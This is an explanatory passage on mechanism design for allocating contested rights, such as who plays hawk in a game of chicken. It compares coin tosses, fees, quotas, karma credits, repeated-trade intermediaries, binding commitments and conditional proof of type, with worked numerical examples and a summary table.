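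Elokda and colleagues also simulated quotas based on the wrong distribution, with about half or twice the right number of "high" claims. These quotas still achieved about half the possible gain, more than people did with karma, but the simulated players followed the rules perfectly. The closest evidence from real people is an earlier experiment by Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm, who gave subjects 20 tokens for 40 rounds, with an even chance of a high value in each. According to Elokda and colleagues, those subjects came close to the best possible result. Quotas may be easier to use well when the designer knows the distribution.

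In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) set the goal of karma as maximizing the product of everyone's long-run payoffs, rather than the sum. Adding up payoffs requires judging whether one driver's hurry matters more than another's. The product avoids this comparison because doubling all of one driver's payoffs doesn't change which allocation has the largest product. Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, karma equilibria maximize this product.

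*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) allows even the distribution of a player's values to be private. Players first report their distributions, and the mechanism sets budgets that protect an honest player even if all the others conspire against her. The protection takes a long time to become useful. In one example with three players, the guarantee for a player whose value is uniform between 2 and 14 is zero after 100 rounds, about 2.7 a round after 10,000, and nearly 3.67 a round in the long run.

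### Why fixed types defeat quotas

If nature draws each h only once, a quota of half "high" reports makes a player with h = 1.8 report "low" half the time and a player with h = 1.2 report "high" half the time. The reports then carry no information, and everyone averages 0.25, as with a coin toss. More rounds don't help, because a quota works only when many draws average out, and each player has only one draw.

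Credits fail for a related reason. A player whose h is always 1.2 has no better round to save her credits for, so she spends them as readily as a player with a high h does.

The fee still works because players pay it in the current round instead of giving something up in another round. The players can report once, and anyone who reports "high" then pays 1.25 in every round. But payments also have a limit, which depends on what happens if a player refuses to take part.

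### When one player already has the right of way

Suppose that, by custom, player 1 plays hawk and player 2 plays dove, and that they keep doing so if either refuses the mechanism. Let each player's h be uniform between 1 and 2. The right to play hawk for one round is worth h + 1, so player 2 should buy it from player 1 whenever player 2's h is higher. These sales would create an average gain of 1/6 per round.

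In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can produce every worthwhile sale in such a case. Their theorem applies when the two sides' possible values vary continuously and overlap, either side can refuse, and nobody subsidizes the sale. A buyer wants to understate his value and a seller to overstate hers. Both will be honest only if the buyer pays what the right is worth to the seller and the seller receives what it is worth to the buyer. Each then gets the full gain from the sale, so someone else has to supply the second 1/6. A fixed price of 2.5 needs no subsidy, but it captures only three quarters of the possible gain.

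Player 1's strong starting position causes the problem. If refusing the mechanism led to a coin toss instead, the players could bid for the right to play hawk. The higher bidder would win and pay her bid to the other player. In equilibrium each player bids (h + 2)/3, so the player with the higher h always wins. Every type does better than with the coin toss, though a player with h = 1.5 gains only about 0.04.

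The limit also doesn't apply when h can only be 1.2 or 1.8. Any fixed price between 2.2 and 2.8 then leads to a sale exactly when player 1's h is low and player 2's is high.

Repetition can remove the limit. Lamba (2022), in *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade*, shows exactly when a buyer and seller who meet repeatedly can make every worthwhile sale, even if either may leave in any round. An intermediary pays the subsidy but charges each of them a fee to continue. In the example with uniform types redrawn every round, each player expects to gain 1/6 in every future round, so even a player with nothing to gain today will pay up to δ/6 a round to stay. The two fees cover the subsidy when δ is at least 1/2, a threshold that Lamba credits to the economists Susan Athey and David Miller.

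Persistent types make efficiency harder to reach, because a player with a bad type today expects a bad type tomorrow and will pay less to stay in the mechanism. Lamba proves that for any degree of persistence short of permanence, full efficiency is possible if the players are patient enough. But for any given discount factor δ below 1, if full efficiency is impossible in a single round, it is also impossible in the repeated game when types are persistent enough. If types never change, repetition does not improve on the one-round optimum.

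Lamba shows that the buyer and seller can achieve the same trades without an intermediary, using payments between themselves, whenever an intermediary could run the scheme without ever expecting to lose money by continuing. They may still prefer an intermediary if each could find out the other's current type. Small regular fees are easier to afford than a single payment at the start, which in Lamba's example would be 14 to 20 times the largest regular fee.

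### Binding commitments and proof

Players who can bind themselves may not need a long relationship. For example, a country could pass a law that takes effect only if its rival passes a matching one. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, shows that when players already know their own types, such conditional commitments let them reach any feasible payoffs that meet the conditions for truthful reporting and participation. They don't need a separate incentive to follow the plan, because they are bound to it.

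Commitment can sustain more outcomes than repetition because players can't quit partway through. This is why the couple's efficient plan worked for p up to 1/2 with a binding mediator but only up to 1/5 with repetition. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* proves more generally that, when types are independent and one punishment works against every type, commitment can sustain every outcome that endless repetition can, but not vice versa. In the chicken example, commitment alone still can't achieve more than 0.25, because a low type would claim to be high.

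*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adds the ability to prove one's type. The paper considers computer agents that can read each other's code, though inspections could play the same role. In chicken, each player could commit to this rule: "If your commitment is the same as mine, I will prove my h to you and let whichever of us has the higher h play hawk. Otherwise I will prove nothing and play hawk." A low type then expects −0.45 from joining and at most −1 from refusing, so both types join. The pair reaches the efficient average of 0.325 without a fee, since nobody can fake a high h.

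The proof may have to be conditional. In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, inspectors who confirm the strength of a country's army would also discover the army's weak point. Suppose a strong country would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and that war costs each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed territory. If the rival thinks the country is unlikely enough to be strong, it offers 0.2 of the territory, which only a weak country accepts. A strong country fights and expects a payoff of 0.6. Opening its bases to inspectors would bring an offer of 0.6, but also an attack on the weak point, so it keeps them closed.

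The rival could instead commit to offering 0.65 if the country proves its strength, and to not exploiting the weak point that the proof exposes. The strong country then gains 0.05, and the rival gets 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from war. If the country could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would do so unprompted, and the rival would take silence as a sign of weakness.

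DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional proof removes the truthful reporting test, leaving only feasibility and participation. The technical demands are heavy, because each side must be able to verify the other's commitment before revealing anything, and the proof must be impossible for any type to forge. The computer programs in DiGiovanni and Clifton's construction avoid checking each other in an endless loop by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves them slightly open to exploitation.

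The next table compares the devices in the example where h is 1.2 or 1.8.

| Device | Works with | What it needs | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Fixed or redrawn types | A signal that both players see | 0.25 |
| Fee of 1.25 | Fixed or redrawn types | Enforceable payments, and an idea of the possible values of h | 0.325 |
| Quota over 100 rounds | Redrawn types | Patience, and the true chance of a high type | 0.319 |
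| One credit each | Redrawn types | Balances both can see, and δ of at least 0.923 | 0.306 |
| Conditional commitment | Fixed or redrawn types | Binding commitments that each side can check | 0.25 |
| Conditional commitment with proof | Fixed or redrawn types | The same, plus proof of h that nobody can forge | 0.325 |

All of these mechanisms require the players to agree on which rule to use, and commitment can make disagreement worse. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two programs arrange a meeting for their owners. The owners prefer different times, and each expects the other's program to give in. Each therefore commits their own program to insisting, and the meeting never happens.

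The remedy is a clause that lets the programs renegotiate if their original instructions lead to a bad outcome. When everyone knows the payoffs, and under mild assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to include this clause. Each then gets at least the lowest payoff she could receive in any efficient outcome. In chicken with h = 1, that minimum is −1, which is better than the −2 from a crash but no better than swerving.
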